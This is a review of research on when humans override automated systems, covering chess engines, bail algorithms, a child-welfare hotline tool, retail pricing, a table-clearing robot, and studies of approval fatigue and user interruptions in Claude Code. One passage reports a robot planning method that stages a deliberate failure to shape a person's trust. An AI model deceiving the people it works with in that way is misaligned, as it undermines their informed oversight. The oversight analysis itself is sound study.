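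If the AI can override only once, the best move to impose is the one with the highest $Q^{\pi_H}$. Choosing when to override is harder because the AI has to compare the gain available now with what it could expect from waiting, without knowing which positions are still to come. With several overrides, the formula is only an approximation, since $Q^{\pi_H}$ assumes that the person makes all the remaining moves herself. In that case, Narayanan and colleagues have the AI override her whenever the estimated gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold works like the override cost $c$, except that the designer chooses it to keep the number of overrides within the budget.

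To estimate the values, the researchers trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games by players of many strengths. Given a position and a rating, the network predicts which move a player at that level would make and how the game would end. They compared a strategy based on these predictions, called Valuemax, with Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400, imposed one move and simulated the rest of the game 64 times.

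Valuemax beat both Stockfish's moves and the players' original moves at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2400, who are better at following up the engine's moves. But these simulations favor Valuemax because the same network chose Valuemax's moves and played out the games.

With repeated overrides, the better strategy depended on how much of the game the person still played. For players rated 800, Valuemax did better than Stockfish when the AI replaced up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it did better only when the AI replaced up to about 5% of them. As the AI takes over more of the game, Stockfish's assumption of perfect play becomes more realistic, so its moves become the better choice.

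Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players from chess clubs, who played 600 games against a computer opponent that imitated players of a similar level. Each person played ten games after a Valuemax move, ten after a Stockfish move and ten after a human move. Detecting the small differences in ordinary positions could have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers chose 100 positions where they expected Valuemax to be at least 20 percentage points better than either alternative.

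For players rated below 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than both, by more than 35 points in the lowest group, rated 800 to 1600. But among the seven players rated 2000 to 2400, the researchers found no difference between Valuemax and Stockfish, despite a predicted gap of 20 points. The network may be worse at predicting strong players. Choosing positions with large predicted gaps also tends to select ones where the network overestimated the gap, although this can't explain why the weakest players gained more than expected.

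The trial supports the idea that the best override depends on who has to continue, but it doesn't show how much Valuemax would help in an ordinary game. The players never experienced an override because they began each game after the imposed move, so they had no plan for the AI to disrupt and no chance to reject its choice. A player who had spent ten moves preparing an attack might follow up a quiet defensive move much worse than the network predicts. Narayanan and colleagues add that an AI that keeps rescuing players from difficult positions may prevent them from learning to handle those positions.

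## What happens when people can override real systems

In the simulations, the researchers knew the true odds and could work out whether an override helped. With real systems, nobody sees what would have happened if the human had made the other choice, so researchers have to estimate it. If that estimate is wrong, their findings about overrides may be wrong too.

Real systems also differ in what happens when the human does nothing. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm's price takes effect unless a manager changes it, much as in an intervention game. A bail judge has to decide every case herself, and an algorithm only advises her. She overrides the algorithm by rejecting its advice, which may take no more effort than following it.

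### Overrides that did harm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges were to consider only this risk, so they nominally had the same goal as the algorithm, as the players in an intervention game do. They rejected 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

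Some of these overrides may only show that a judge wanted to release more people than the algorithm did, even if she agreed with it about who was risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 83 of 100 defendants, which was the average, they compare her choices with the 83 defendants the algorithm rates as least risky. But the judge has detained some of those 83, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers could estimate this because chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Strict and lenient judges saw defendants with similar scores, so the behavior of those released by lenient judges shows roughly how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

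On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin to choose their overrides. In terms of the four cases, most judges' overrides were harmful on balance. But the method estimates each judge's average, so it can't identify the good decisions that even a poor judge must sometimes have made.

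The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases, so a court couldn't have told them apart by override rate alone. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, with no detectable change in misconduct. These judges resemble a driver who overrates the risk of a rare accident, except that their error grew after a vivid case and presumably faded later. A fixed transition model could represent a judge's average bias but not these swings.

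Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the medical guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart condition, had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment.

A harmful override is easier to recognize when the system never fails. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a robot arm that cleared a table, with 201 participants online and 20 in person. When the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object herself. The rewards were as follows.

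| | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these rewards, she should let the robot take the glass only if she thinks it will succeed more than three-quarters of the time. The threshold for the can is two-thirds, and she should never stop the robot from taking a bottle. If she thinks it has a 70% chance of success, she should let it take the can but not the glass.

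The robot could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the glass because they feared the glass would break. The intervention game explains this well, since overriding the robot was reasonable given what they believed. Those who let the robot carry the glass were right not to override it.

When the robot started with the bottles, people saw it succeed, came to trust it, and intervened significantly less often than with a robot that went for the most valuable object first, which is much like the naive AI. The 2017 game doesn't explain this result, because the robot that started with the bottles corrected people's beliefs instead of working around them, and no AI in the game can do that.

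Chen and colleagues also consider a robot that is likely to drop the glass. If the person trusts the robot too much, the researchers' planning method makes it fail on purpose with a bottle, so that she will step in when it reaches for the glass. This can prevent a missed override, but she takes the staged failure to be real.

We don't know how far these results carry over to cars, where a passenger who fears a crash has much more to lose. Chen and colleagues built their model of trust from the choices of people who each received a dollar for completing the study, so the points were probably not worth money to the participants.

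### Overrides that helped

One judge in ten did better than the algorithm when overriding it. These judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight than the others on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could often tell when a system was wrong. These workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the tool labeled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject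 it.

A software fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When workers investigated a case with a score that was too low, the agency offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other cases in this range.

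Workers also overrode the "mandatory" label more often when it was a mistake. They rejected 34% of all cases with this label and 43% of those that should not have had it. They still investigated the other 57% of the mislabeled cases. Some of those decisions were probably missed overrides, although something the caller said might have given a worker good reason to investigate.

These comparisons treat the recalculated score as the right one, but a score with correct inputs can still be a bad prediction. Outcomes are also known only for families the county investigated. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless the workers were using information the faulty tool had missed. They could still look up the original records and had learned to do the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both probably helped, and ask whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as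 well.

In business, the same people can make both helpful and harmful overrides. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could override a data-driven stocking tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining products. This is likely because data are less useful for predicting a product's future while its market is changing, which makes a merchant's own knowledge more useful.

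*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando that provide the most direct evidence on the effect of overrides. The company's algorithm sets discounts separately for each country. Managers who specialize in a type of clothing can lower the price further, and their changes accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. The researchers randomly blocked some of these changes to see what the algorithm's price would have earned.

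The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only changes that a company formula predicted would do badly. Blocking them raised profits, most of all where the prediction was worst. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and included every kind of change. Blocking all of them reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. The changes that the formula rated highly increased profits. Blocking the ones it rated poorly again seemed to help, but this time the effect was not statistically significant.

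The managers knew about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they had to choose a single discount for all countries. A manager could therefore be right that a coat was overpriced in Germany and still lose money by discounting it everywhere.

A system could also use the Zalando formula to block some overrides instead of making all of them harder. The formula compares the predicted profit margins of the two prices, so it can block a bad change however strongly the manager believes in it. But it would also block a good change if the prediction didn't account for the manager's reason.

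### Dangerous commands that people approved

When a human doesn't override a system, she may have missed a bad action or been right not to intervene. An observer can tell which only by knowing which of the system's actions were bad. Anthropic, an AI company, arranged to have this information for Claude Code, its software agent that writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer.

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Nearly all the commands may have been safe, or users may have stopped reading them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced the command in one request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

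An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of about half a percentage point.

The testers also got worse with time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is only slightly higher than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse. The two groups were doing different work, but late in a session the testers may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

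Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In an intervention game, the only cost is the cost of overriding. Refusing a command takes about as much effort as approving it, so the game would predict that people refuse every command they think is harmful. The testers probably didn't notice the danger, so making it easier to refuse wouldn't have helped them.

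Inattention can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a proper check takes ten seconds. A user who checks everything spends almost three hours for each dangerous command she finds. She is better off not checking if the damage would take an hour to repair, but she should check if the command might destroy a company's customer records. A user who weighs the time spent checking against the likely damage would also check less after 50 harmless requests, so the testers' declining attention doesn't prove that they were acting out of habit.

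Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan requires one review instead of dozens, and it concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does. But some of these rejections are probably requests for changes rather than signs that the plan was bad.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing most requests with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check makes a harmful override by blocking a harmless command.

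Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

### From approving to interrupting

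Users can also approve everything in advance and interrupt the agent if something goes wrong. The agent then continues unless the user steps in, which is much closer to an intervention game. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this behavior changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026.

| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
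|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved in advance | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

(A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

Experienced users thus give the agent more freedom but interrupt it more often. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. Experienced users may also have learned where the agent tends to go wrong. A human with fixed beliefs and a fixed override cost would show neither trend.

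Other explanations are possible. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group. Experienced users may also assign longer tasks, and a longer turn gives them more chances to interrupt.

The figures also don't show whether interrupting improved the result. Anthropic had its model, Claude, classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which is the closest match to an override in the game. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to go on alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step personally, such as testing the program. Many interruptions were therefore not objections to the agent's last action.

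Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct or because they had become better at giving instructions, but the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

On difficult tasks, people seem to rely more on the agent to raise problems. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Among customers who build their own agents with Anthropic's models, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, partly because checking each step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not ask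 at the right moments.

### Does a higher cost deter people?

None of these studies randomly varied how much effort overriding took, so they don't directly test the game's prediction that people override less when it takes more effort. The Zalando experiments came closest, but they blocked a change after the manager had proposed it. They show what the overrides did to profits and revenue, but not how many changes she would have proposed if each had taken an extra hour. In the robot experiment, the stakes differed between objects, but stepping in always earned zero.

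In Allegheny County, overriding a "mandatory" label took extra effort because workers needed a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 58% of the cases whose correct score would have qualified for the label before the county introduced the tool, and 71% afterwards. However, the label also came with a high risk score, which alone may have persuaded some workers to investigate.

A judge who departs from a recommendation may also risk blame if the decision turns out badly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright suggests that they reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended leniency.

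Unlike the cost in an intervention game, blame falls on the judge alone, and only if the result is bad. Some people may enjoy overriding. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over an algorithm's output. For such people, the override cost might be negative, which the game's definition rules out.

Elections change the pressure on judges without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain in the period just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant just before an election presumably risks more if the defendant commits a crime, so the change fits the game's prediction. But the misconduct rate changed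 little, so the pressure prevented many overrides without noticeably improving the results.
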